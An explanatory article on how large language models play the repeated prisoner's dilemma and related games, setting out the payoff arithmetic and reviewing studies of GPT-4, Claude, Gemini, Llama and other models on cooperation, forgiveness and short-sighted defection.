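# Language models that defect when cooperating would pay them more over time

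## When cooperating is the selfish choice

In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly in a single round, but all do worse if everyone does so. Economists usually study this through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating means giving up something now so that the other player gains more, and defecting means declining to do so. Researchers now put large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into the same game. One reason is that companies have begun to use these models as agents that negotiate and buy on people's behalf. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, argues that the way a model plays then affects what its user ends up with.

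A player who meets the same partner many times can often earn more in total by cooperating than by taking the best payoff in each round. Language models sometimes finish with fewer points than they could have because they exploit a partner who would have kept cooperating, or refuse to cooperate again after a single defection. Against some partners, though, a player who cares only about its own total should defect.

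In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate (R, for reward) and 1 point if both defect (P, for punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, for temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (S, for sucker's payoff). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers often also require 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating. Larger groups face the same problem when, for example, they fish from one lake or pay into a common fund.

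The prompt in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) describes an interaction with another agent over several rounds. In each round, both sides pick L or R without knowing the other's choice. The prompt gives the points for each combination and states that the model's final reward is its total over all rounds. It then lists both sides' moves and points from the previous round and ends with a request for one letter with no explanation. It never mentions prisoners, cooperation or defection.

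Other researchers show the model more of the past. Affonso's sample prompt, for round 7 of 10, lists all six earlier rounds: four of mutual cooperation, then two in which the partner defected while the model cooperated. After the model names its next move, a program adds the result to the record, which the model reads in the next round. Everything the model knows about this partner comes from that record. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), which uses the same 5/3/1/0 payoffs, the program records a defection if it still cannot read the model's reply after one retry, so a recorded defection may not have been a choice.

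### How much future is enough

Suppose that after every round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. (Some papers give the stopping probability instead, w = 1 − δ.) At δ = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average, and the players never know whether the current round is the last.

Suppose also that the partner plays grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates with this partner expects to earn

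R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects at once gets T in the first round. The partner then defects in every later round, and the player can do no better than to defect as well, so the expected total is

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

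With the payoffs above, this is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperating earns 3/0.2 = 15 points in expectation and defecting earns 5 + 0.8/0.2 = 9. Defecting gains 2 points in the first round but loses 2 in every later round. The player can expect four more rounds, so it gives up 8 points to gain 2. Waiting to defect does not help either, because the chance of another round never changes and so the comparison is the same in every round.

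Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is milder. A player who defects against tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while the partner defects. The defection gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, so cooperation needs a δ of at least 2/3. Between 0.5 and 2/3, the better choice depends on which of the two strategies the partner uses. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner earns 7.5 points, while alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 7.8. At δ = 0.8, steady cooperation earns the most against both strategies.

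Both strategies are forms of reciprocity, which means deciding whether to cooperate based on how others have behaved. A selfish player has a reason to cooperate only if its partner reciprocates.

### Partners who give no reason to cooperate

The general result behind these sums is the folk theorem. If players give enough weight to the future, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that the game allows and that leave every player better off than the worst the others could hold it to. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 point per round by defecting, so steady cooperation at 3 points each qualifies. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version in which players discount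 later payoffs and would have reason to carry out their threats. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma example, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. At 1/2, cooperation becomes possible, along with many other patterns.

"Possible" is as far as the theorem goes. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ, however patient the players are. Against a partner who plays always defect, which means defecting in every round whatever the other does, each act of cooperation simply throws away a point. At the other extreme is the partner who cooperates unconditionally. It never retaliates, so defecting against it costs nothing later. The expected totals at δ = 0.8 are:

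| Partner's strategy | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 15 | 9 | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | 9 | Cooperate |
| Always defect | 0 | 5 | Defect |
| Always cooperate | 15 | 25 | Defect |

The strategy that earns a player most against a given strategy of the others is its best response. A model that defects against an unconditional cooperator has found it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) contains a good example. The researchers set models against five fixed strategies without revealing which one a model faced. After each sentence of a model's written reasoning, they read off how probable the model took each type of partner to be and how likely it was to defect. At round 14 of one game against an unconditional cooperator, the probability of defecting surged once the model's estimate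 had settled on the right type. Anyone counting cooperative moves would mark this down as a failure. By the standard of self-interest it was correct play. (Self-interest here means the total payoff a model is told to maximise or is scored on. The word implies nothing about what a model wants.)

### When both players know the last round

Many experiments announce a fixed number of rounds, which changes what theory predicts. In a ten-round game, nothing follows round ten, so defecting there earns more whatever the partner does. If both players will defect in round ten, cooperating in round nine can't lead to cooperation later, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Two players who follow this reasoning, called backward induction, earn 10 points each, while cooperating throughout would have earned them 30 each.

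The step about round ten holds against every partner, but the steps about earlier rounds depend on each player being sure that the other is selfish, reasons the same way, and is equally sure in return. Against a partner known to play grim trigger, the best plan in a ten-round game is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32 points, compared with 14 for defecting from the start.

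In the main model of *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), the first player believes there is a small chance that the second can only play tit-for-tat. If the second is in fact an ordinary selfish player, any departure from tit-for-tat reveals this, and both then defect to the end. So while many rounds remain, the second player does better to imitate tit-for-tat, and the first does better to cooperate, even though the second may be imitating. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection stays below a fixed limit, which depends on the size of that initial chance and on the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so nearly all rounds of a long enough game are cooperative.

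The limit is loose, as they acknowledged. With the 5/3/1/0 payoffs and a doubt of one in ten, the proof guarantees the imitation only while more than 62 rounds remain, so it doesn't cover a ten-round game. A cruder calculation is more useful for a game that short. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare two plans, grim trigger and always defect, and ask how likely the partner must be to play grim trigger before a player should do the same. For ten rounds at these payoffs, the threshold is one chance in 17, so a player can sensibly start such a game by cooperating.

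Affonso tested 25 language models in ten-round cooperation games and found that they varied widely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and fell to zero in the tenth, a pattern that Affonso compares to the reputation-building described by Kreps and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, where cooperation cannot earn a player anything. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Its record looks the most short-sighted, but its cooperation rate alone is not enough to establish that, because it does not show how much its partners would have given in return.

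People do not follow the simple theory either. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments with 2,415 people. By their seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% did when it could not. Three strategies, always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, account for most of what they did. Embrey and colleagues found that when people know which round is the last, they learn to cooperate early and defect late, and the first defection comes earlier only slowly as they gain experience.

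### What counts as short-sighted defection

Short-sighted defection is defecting although, given how the other players respond, cooperating would earn the defector more in total. To apply the term to a language model, three things have to be true:

1. The model's goal in the game is its own total payoff.
2. A more cooperative strategy would have earned more against these particular partners.
3. The model had the information to see this.

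A small change in the goal a model is given can turn the same move from an error into a success. Suppose a researcher tells a model to finish ahead of its partner. Against grim trigger at δ = 0.8, steady cooperation produces a tie at 15 points each, while immediate defection gives the model 9 points and its partner 4. Defecting therefore achieves the model's goal, even though it earns the model 6 points fewer than cooperating would.

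A player must judge from the rules and the record of play whether cooperating earns more, and these may give it little information. In the basic prompt of Pal and colleagues, the model learns only that there are "several rounds". That is enough against a grim-trigger partner, because cooperating earns more if the player expects more than one further round. The partner's strategy is harder to judge. If a player thinks its partner follows either grim trigger or always defect, then at δ = 0.8 it should open with cooperation when it puts the probability of grim trigger above one in seven. Dal Bó and Fréchette use this kind of break-even belief to predict where people will cooperate, and it is a better predictor than whether cooperation can be an equilibrium.

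The choice is harder when a player knows that its partner is either a grim-trigger player or an unconditional cooperator, but not which. The two behave identically until someone defects, so the player can only tell them apart by defecting, and a grim-trigger partner will then never cooperate again. At δ = 0.8, the player should keep cooperating if it thinks the probability of grim trigger is above five-eighths, and should otherwise defect. Either choice may turn out to be wrong, because no strategy does best against both partners, so a model that took a reasonable gamble and lost was not being short-sighted.

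The natural measure of the error is the payoff lost relative to the best response:

loss = (expected total of the best response to these partners) − (expected total of the model's strategy).

A player who defects at once against grim trigger at δ = 0.8 loses 15 − 9 = 6 points, or 40% of what was available. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) defines nearly the same quantity, called adaptive regret, with the best response drawn from a chosen set of strategies.

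This calculation must let the partner react. External regret, a more common measure, holds the partner's moves fixed and compares a player's earnings with what another choice would have earned against them. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) works through the problem this causes with tit-for-tat. If two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds, each earns 300 points. Always defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so each player's external regret is 200 points. But the partner would have copied each defection in the next round, leaving the defector with only 104. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) showed that in some settings, any sequence of play that does well when the measure counts the partner's reactions must do badly when it ignores them.

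Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, found that people make this mistake too, even with almost all the uncertainty removed. They told 100 students and 149 online workers that a computer would play grim trigger against them, quizzed them on what that meant, and showed them the computer's next move before each choice. The payoffs again put the threshold at δ = 0.5. Two students and one online worker played all 24 games without an error. The students averaged 3,835 points, about 5% less than the 4,050 that the optimal policy would have earned. This percentage somewhat understates their errors, since even the worst possible play would have earned 2,745. At δ = 0.7, where cooperation was plainly right, about a quarter of the students' opening moves were defections.

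They also made the opposite error, exploited cooperation, which is cooperating with a partner who defects in return and whom no amount of cooperation will win back. At δ = 0.8, a player who always cooperates against a partner who always defects earns nothing, while defecting would have earned 5 points. The loss formula counts both this error and short-sighted defection, so one has to look at the moves to tell which error caused a large loss. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, 52 of the 100 students cooperated at least once after their own defection had set the computer to defect for the rest of the game, earning 15 points in a round where defecting would have earned 30.

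## GPT-4 and the partner who defects once

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an early example of a language model that kept defecting after its partner defected once. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, but GPT-4 never cooperated again. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) calls this play "particularly unforgiving and selfish". GPT-4 earned more this way than it would have by returning to cooperation, so the defection was not short-sighted. It failed more clearly in another game in the same experiments, where it did not take turns.

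The 2023 preprint covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version covers GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Each model had to answer with a single token, roughly one word, so it could not reason in writing before it chose. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. Today's leading models are several generations newer and usually reason at length before answering, so the scores below show how models played in 2023.

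### The match, round by round

Akata and colleagues first ran 1,224 matches of ten rounds each, across six families of two-player games. GPT-4 did best, with 85% of the maximum score overall and 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family. The maximum is the most a model could score if its partner always made the move that suited the model best, so a high percentage is weak evidence that a model responded well to its actual partner.

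Akata and colleagues then looked at one prisoner's dilemma in detail. Each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. In the prompt, they gave the model these payoffs and the results so far, told it that the game would last ten rounds with the same player, and asked it to choose option J or option F. Besides the other language models, GPT-4 faced three scripted partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on. They added the third to see whether a model would start to trust a partner again.

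In round 1, GPT-4 cooperated and the partner defected, so GPT-4 got 0 points and the partner 10. In round 2, the partner cooperated and GPT-4 defected, which was a reasonable precaution because the partner had only defected so far. In round 3, the partner cooperated again, even though GPT-4 had just defected, and GPT-4 defected again. After that round, GPT-4 had some reason to think that this partner did not retaliate. The remaining seven rounds went the same way, and Akata and colleagues report a final score of 90 to 10 in GPT-4's favor.

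If GPT-4 had forgiven the partner at once, it would have earned 8 points in each of the last nine rounds, or 72 in total. By refusing to forgive, it earned 18 points more. The partner finished with 10 points instead of the 82 it would have had if GPT-4 had forgiven it.

Refusing to forgive lowers a player's score only if the partner reacts. The last column of the table shows what the same strategies would earn against a partner who also defects in round 1 but then copies GPT-4's previous move.

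| How GPT-4 plays | GPT-4's points, scripted partner | Partner's points, scripted partner | GPT-4's points, copying partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates once, then always defects (what it did) | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Defects in round 2 only | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| Always cooperates | 72 | 82 | 72 |
| Always defects | 95 | 5 | 50 |

GPT-4's actual moves would have earned 22 fewer points against the copying partner than steady cooperation. This loss is hypothetical because none of the three scripts reacted to GPT-4's moves. The closest to a real test was the match with text-davinci-003, which defected twice and cooperated eight times. GPT-4 responded to the first defection by defecting for the rest of the game and won 83 to 23, so being unforgiving raised its score in this match too.

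### Whether the known ending excuses it

One defence of GPT-4's defection is that it was told the game would last ten rounds. Akata and colleagues accept that constant defection is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. But defecting against the scripted partner would be the best response even if the game had no known end, because that partner never retaliates.

Against a partner who copies the player's previous move, knowing when the game ends is a reason to defect only in the last round. After a bad first round, the best plan is to cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10, which earns 74 points. Defecting from round 2 onwards earns 50, and a player could justify it only by believing that the partner was likely to defect anyway.

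GPT-4 does not seem to have reasoned backward from the last round. A player who did so would defect at least in that round, but GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with the unconditional cooperator, earning 80 points when constant defection would have earned 100. It also cooperated in all ten rounds when it played against itself. In further tests, Akata and colleagues looked at the last round and varied the probability that the game would continue, and GPT-4 did not adjust to either. Its moves fit grim trigger, and this rule happened to produce nearly the highest possible score against the partner who defects once.

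The researchers also tested whether the wording of the prompt caused this behavior. They shuffled and renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, framed the game with two different stories, made the game longer, and added an explicit goal, which the basic prompt lacks. GPT-4 still kept defecting after its partner defected once. In all but two combinations of labels and currencies, both players cooperated in at most a tenth of rounds. The two exceptions both used coins.

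When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round and earned 95 points, the most possible against this partner. So GPT-4 could exploit a cooperative partner when the prompt described one, although it had not done so when it had to infer the partner's behavior from the record.

When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the defection. They took the idea from an experiment in which people forgave more readily after hearing the same thing. They present the change as an improvement, and it does raise the pair's combined score. But each round in which GPT-4 forgives this partner lowers its own score by 2 points and raises the partner's by 8. The same prompt could raise GPT-4's own score with a partner who copies its moves.

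### Refusing to take turns

The Battle of the Sexes is a coordination game in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the football fan gets 10 points and the ballet fan 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play repeatedly often settle on taking turns, which earns each player an average of 8.5 points per round.

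Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 the part of the football fan, with the neutral labels J and F for the two options, and paired it with a script that alternated, starting with football. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds. It matched the partner in five of them and earned 50 points, but would have earned 85 by following the alternation. Unlike its play in the prisoner's dilemma, this lowered GPT-4's own score. The known length of the game doesn't justify the choice, because choosing football when the partner chooses ballet earns nothing in any round, including the last.

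Holding out for football can be a sensible gamble at the start, because a partner who gives in will then choose it every time. This partner showed no sign of giving in, and GPT-4 could detect the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move as well as play, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, but its own choices did not follow from its predictions. When they showed it the same record as a game between two other players, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 3.

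Akata and colleagues improved GPT-4's play by prompting it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5. It matched its partner in eight rounds instead of five, which works out to 71 points instead of 50.

To test whether the prompt also helps with real people, Akata and colleagues recruited 195 participants, who each played ten rounds of both games. They told participants that the opponent might be a person or a machine, but it was always GPT-4, with the predict-first prompt for one group and without it for the other. In the Battle of the Sexes, people facing the prompted version coordinated with it more often and scored more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the prompted version, but participants' scores did not measurably change.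 People were also more likely to take the prompted version for a human.

It makes sense that the prompt helped more in the Battle of the Sexes than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first game, a player who knows the partner's next move does best by matching it. In the second, a selfish player's only reason to cooperate is how the partner will react in later rounds, and a forecast of the partner's next move doesn't cover that.

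### Other models, longer games

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, argued that matches of about ten rounds were too short for a model to work out what its partner was doing, and that earlier researchers had not checked whether models understood the prompt. Their own games lasted 100 rounds, with the 5/3/1/0 payoffs, and the prompt told models the length of the game and to get as many points as possible in the long run. They quizzed Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 on the rules and the record of play, and revised the prompt until the answers were mostly correct. Adding running totals helped a good deal, because Llama 2 was poor at adding up the points.

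The partners in these games chose at random, with a fixed probability of cooperating that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. The three models behaved quite differently:

- Llama 2 almost always defected when the partner cooperated less than 40% of the time. Once the partner defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds, it switched to forgiving nearly everything.
- GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It still cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with mostly hostile partners, and never reached full cooperation even with a partner who always cooperated.
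- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with any partner who ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with one who never did. Of the standard strategies, grim trigger fitted it best throughout.

GPT-4 was therefore not the only model of the period to play unforgivingly, though not all models did. Llama 3 played much like GPT-4, and it also did not exploit the partner that always cooperated.

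Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as more cooperative than people usually are. In terms of self-interest, though, that cooperation was a mistake. A random partner's moves don't depend on what the other player does, so defecting is always the best response. Against a partner who cooperates 80% of the time, defecting earns an average of 4.2 points per round and cooperating earns 2.4. Llama 3, which seems the least friendly of the three models, lost the fewest points by cooperating. The models could not know from the prompt that their partner was random, so some forgiveness would have been reasonable early on. After dozens of rounds in which the partner's moves bore no relation to their own, they had little reason to keep forgiving. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only random partners, so their results don't show how much forgiveness would earn from a partner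 who responds to it.

They also found that the amount of history in the prompt can change how a model plays. Against a partner who always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. If the prompt contained the whole record, it then drifted back, and after round 50 it was cooperating all the time with a partner who had never once cooperated. Showing it only the last ten rounds cured this. (In other experiments, long records have instead kept retaliation going.)

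*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) describes a tournament in which language models played against 240 established strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers modelled it on those that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran from 1980. Matches lasted either 50 rounds or until a 5% chance of stopping came up, and the researchers repeated each pairing 20 times. The paper reports that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, and that they were nice (not the first to defect), provocable (quick to answer a defection) and generous (willing to let some defections pass). If so, these models were more forgiving than GPT-4.

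The evidence for this is thin. Singh and colleagues don't name the models they tested, and their table of behavioural scores includes classical strategies but no language models. Their main results count wins and the gap between the two players' scores, which are poor measures of self-interest. Tit-for-tat, for example, can never outscore its partner in a match, yet it won Axelrod's tournament on total points. A further test, in which the partner changed strategy partway through the match, compared the models with only ten people. The results table shows the models adapting faster, in 3.7 rounds against 5.4, but the introduction says they were slower.

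In Affonso's ten-round games, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. These figures don't show whether it would behave like GPT-4 in the match described above, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect straight after a defection. The high rate after cooperation suggests that Opus 4.6 usually forgives a partner who cooperates again, but it also includes matches in which nobody had defected. To tell the two strategies apart, a researcher has to look at what a model does when its partner cooperates just after the model has defected.

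## Five models told to maximise their own points

The round that distinguishes tit-for-tat from grim trigger may never occur in ordinary play. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by describing each possible outcome of the previous round to a model and asking for its next move. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

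Under a neutral prompt, all five models kept cooperating with a partner who cooperated. When the researchers added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points," Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost every time. Against some partners, they would lose about two-thirds of the points they could have earned by doing this.

### A strategy in five numbers

A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways: both players cooperate, only the partner defects, only the player defects, or both defect. If a player considers only the previous round, five probabilities of cooperating fully describe their strategy, one for the opening move and one for each of these outcomes.

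| Strategy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It keeps exploiting a partner who doesn't retaliate, but tries cooperating again after a round of mutual defection. Forgiver defects only in the round after a partner exploits it, then cooperates again even if the partner also defected in that round.

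Pal and colleagues asked each model each of the five questions 50 times and took the share of cooperative answers as the probability of a cooperative answer. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50, first under the neutral prompt and then with the added sentence.

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
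| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 → 0 | 50 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 50 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 → 0 | 50 → 12 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 21 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 50 → 0 | 50 → 15 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 27 → 16 | 50 → 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 13 → 0 | 49 → 0 | 28 → 0 |

Under the neutral prompt, Claude played Forgiver exactly and GPT-4o played grim trigger exactly. GPT-5 fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift. Gemini was close to win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama played a lenient version of tit-for-tat. With the added sentence, Llama moved to grim trigger and GPT-5 became somewhat less forgiving, but both still opened with cooperation and kept cooperating with a partner who did the same. Gemini and GPT-4o always opened with defection and never cooperated after a defection. They still gave a few cooperative answers after mutual cooperation, which they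 could never reach in a real match.

### What the added sentence changes

The size of this effect is odd, because the added sentence changes no payoff and the neutral prompt already states that the final reward is the total over all rounds. But the neutral prompt doesn't tell the model to pursue that reward. The added sentence does, and every experiment also included a general instruction to follow specified goals. With the added sentence, it is clear that a model should judge its play by its own total.

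Pal and colleagues class the instruction to maximise one's own points as competitive, along with "Try to get more points than the other agent." But steady mutual cooperation ends in a tie, so the two goals can call for opposite moves. Claude defected in all 250 trials of each instruction. GPT-5 cooperated in only 2 of 250 trials when told to outscore the other agent, but opened with cooperation every time when told to maximise its own points.

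Another version of the instruction read "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." All five models then cooperated in every first round and after every round of mutual cooperation. If they played one another with these strategies for an average of 100 rounds, each would earn 300 points per match. That is more than twice the 136 points that Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o would average when told to maximise only their own points. Their partners' instructions also changed, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing a model's own instruction.

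### When always defecting is a mistake

Suppose a match has a 0.01 probability of ending after each round, so it lasts 100 rounds on average. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns an average of 3/0.01 = 300 points. Always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the expected 99 rounds after it, or 104 in total. Compared with cooperating, the defector gains 2 points in the first round and loses an average of 198 afterwards.

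Against Forgiver, the same strategy is correct. Forgiver cooperates in the first round and the defector gets 5. Forgiver then defects once, so the defector gets 1, and after this round of mutual defection it cooperates again. The defector's payoffs run 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, with an expected total of

(5 + 0.99 × 1) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 301.

A player who always defects against Forgiver earns 5 points and then 1 in each pair of rounds, the same total of 6 as two rounds of mutual cooperation. The defector comes out slightly ahead because the 5 comes first and the match may end before the 1. At these payoffs, always defecting is the best response to Forgiver at any stopping probability above zero. As Pal and colleagues point out, two Forgivers are therefore not in equilibrium.

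The models' own neutral strategies give a realistic range of partners. Applying the same arithmetic to the measured probabilities gives these totals for a match of 100 expected rounds:

| Partner, under the neutral prompt | Always defecting earns | Claude's neutral strategy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 301 | 300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 220 | 298 |
| GPT-4o | 104 | 300 |
| GPT-5 | 301 | 300 |
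| Llama 3.3 70B | 274 | 300 |
| All five | 1,200 | 1,498 |

If Claude switched from Forgiver to always defecting, it would gain one point each against itself and GPT-5, but lose about 300 points against the other three models, mostly against GPT-4o. The switch is therefore short-sighted against the group as a whole.

A model that knows nothing about its partner can't be sure which case it is in, but in matches this long it risks little by cautiously trying to cooperate. A player using grim trigger against a partner who always defects loses 1 point, in the first round. If the partner plays grim trigger too, the player gains 196 points over always defecting. If these are the only two possibilities, cooperation is the better opening whenever the chance of meeting grim trigger is above 1 in 197.

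The researchers chose 100 rounds for scoring, and that number does not appear in the prompt. In a shorter match, a model that always defected against grim trigger would give up fewer points.

### Who wins the tournaments

Pal and colleagues also ran tournaments by calculating what the measured strategies would earn against one another. Each strategy played all five, including a copy of itself. When every model was told to maximise its own points, Llama came first with a total of 897, followed by GPT-5 with 769, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o with 678 each.

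The most that any strategy could have earned from these five partners is 900 points: 100 from each of the three that defect and 300 from each of the other two. Llama's grim trigger strategy fell 3 points short because it lost one point to each defector by opening with cooperation. The three defectors each fell 222 points short because they failed to cooperate with Llama and GPT-5. GPT-5 fell 131 points short because it usually offered cooperation again after a round of mutual defection, and the three defectors exploited the offer every time.

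The paper's main text reports that Claude won 12 of the 15 tournaments with neutral wording and attributes the wins to Forgiver. But in the supplement's detailed results, Claude comes first or joint first in only seven, and last in two. The margins are often tiny. In the basic tournament, the five models scored between 1,455 and 1,498 points because they cooperated with one another nearly all the time.

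Forgiver does well in this group because none of the others defects persistently. Against a partner that always defects, it would earn about 50 points in a match of 100 expected rounds, while grim trigger would earn 99. Gemini won the tournament with the highest stopping probability and the two in which players gave up the most points by cooperating. In all three, it often defected in the first round, and partners such as Claude kept returning to cooperation afterwards.

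### Whether the models look ahead

If a model cooperates because it expects to earn more that way, it should cooperate less when the future is short or when cooperating means giving up more points. Pal and colleagues tested this by adding a line that gave the chance of the interaction ending after each round, set at 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Up to 20%, steady cooperation earns more than defecting against both grim trigger and tit-for-tat. At 50%, it earns the same as defecting against grim trigger and less against tit-for-tat, so a player who looks ahead should be less willing to cooperate.

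Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the chance of the game ending rose, from 49 of 50 trials at 1% to fewer than half at 50%. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation, but after exploiting its partner it returned to cooperation in 43 trials at 1% and only 9 at 50%. Claude played Forgiver at all four values, and Llama played grim trigger. GPT-4o's answers changed without a clear trend.

These results are still an improvement on GPT-4's. Pal and colleagues note that GPT-4 began to defect in every round once its prompt mentioned any chance, however small, that the game would end.

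Llama's strategy never changed, and it is an equilibrium at all four values. Gemini and GPT-5 adapted, but their strategies are not an equilibrium at any of the four. A model can follow a fixed rule that is an equilibrium without calculating anything, so playing an equilibrium strategy is poor evidence of foresight.

In a second test, mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points and mutual defection earned each x, while a lone defector got 10 + x and a lone cooperator got nothing. Raising x increased the points a player gave up by cooperating and shrank the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. At x = 10 that advantage disappeared, so a selfish player had no reason to cooperate. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation in all 50 trials, while Gemini did so in 14 and GPT-5 in 8.

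The third test was a real match of ten rounds, with the length announced and the full history in the prompt. Each model played once against every model, including itself. GPT-5 defected in the tenth round of every match and never earlier, while the other models cooperated to the end. This earned GPT-5 32 points instead of 30 against each of the other four models. It didn't apply the same reasoning to earlier rounds, and with such cooperative partners it had no reason to.

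The last-round split that Affonso found between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also appears in related models. Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56% and 59% of the time. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes tests of smaller models that run on local computers. The most capable of them played differently when the game had a known end, but none defected in the last round. According to the paper, this is because a model recognises the type of game and retrieves a matching strategy without working through the rounds.

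This explanation fits much of what Pal and colleagues found. When their prompt described a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 trials, so these models distinguish a one-off game from a repeated one. But Claude's cooperation in the repeated game didn't depend on how long the game would last, and it hardly depended on how many points Claude gave up by cooperating. A single sentence in the prompt reversed it completely without changing the payoffs. Claude seems to have had two fixed ways of playing and to have switched between them based on the prompt's wording. That looks more like habit than planning, as does much of the cooperation by GPT-4o and Llama. The evidence for planning is better for GPT-5 and, in part, for Gemini.

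Another possibility is that training has given some models a lasting preference for cooperation, and that they cooperate in the last round on purpose. Affonso suggests this for the newer Claude models, whose written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, but can't rule out that they don't reason backward from the end. If Claude Sonnet 4 has such a preference, it must be weak, because telling the model to maximise its points was enough to remove it.

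### What a one-letter answer leaves out

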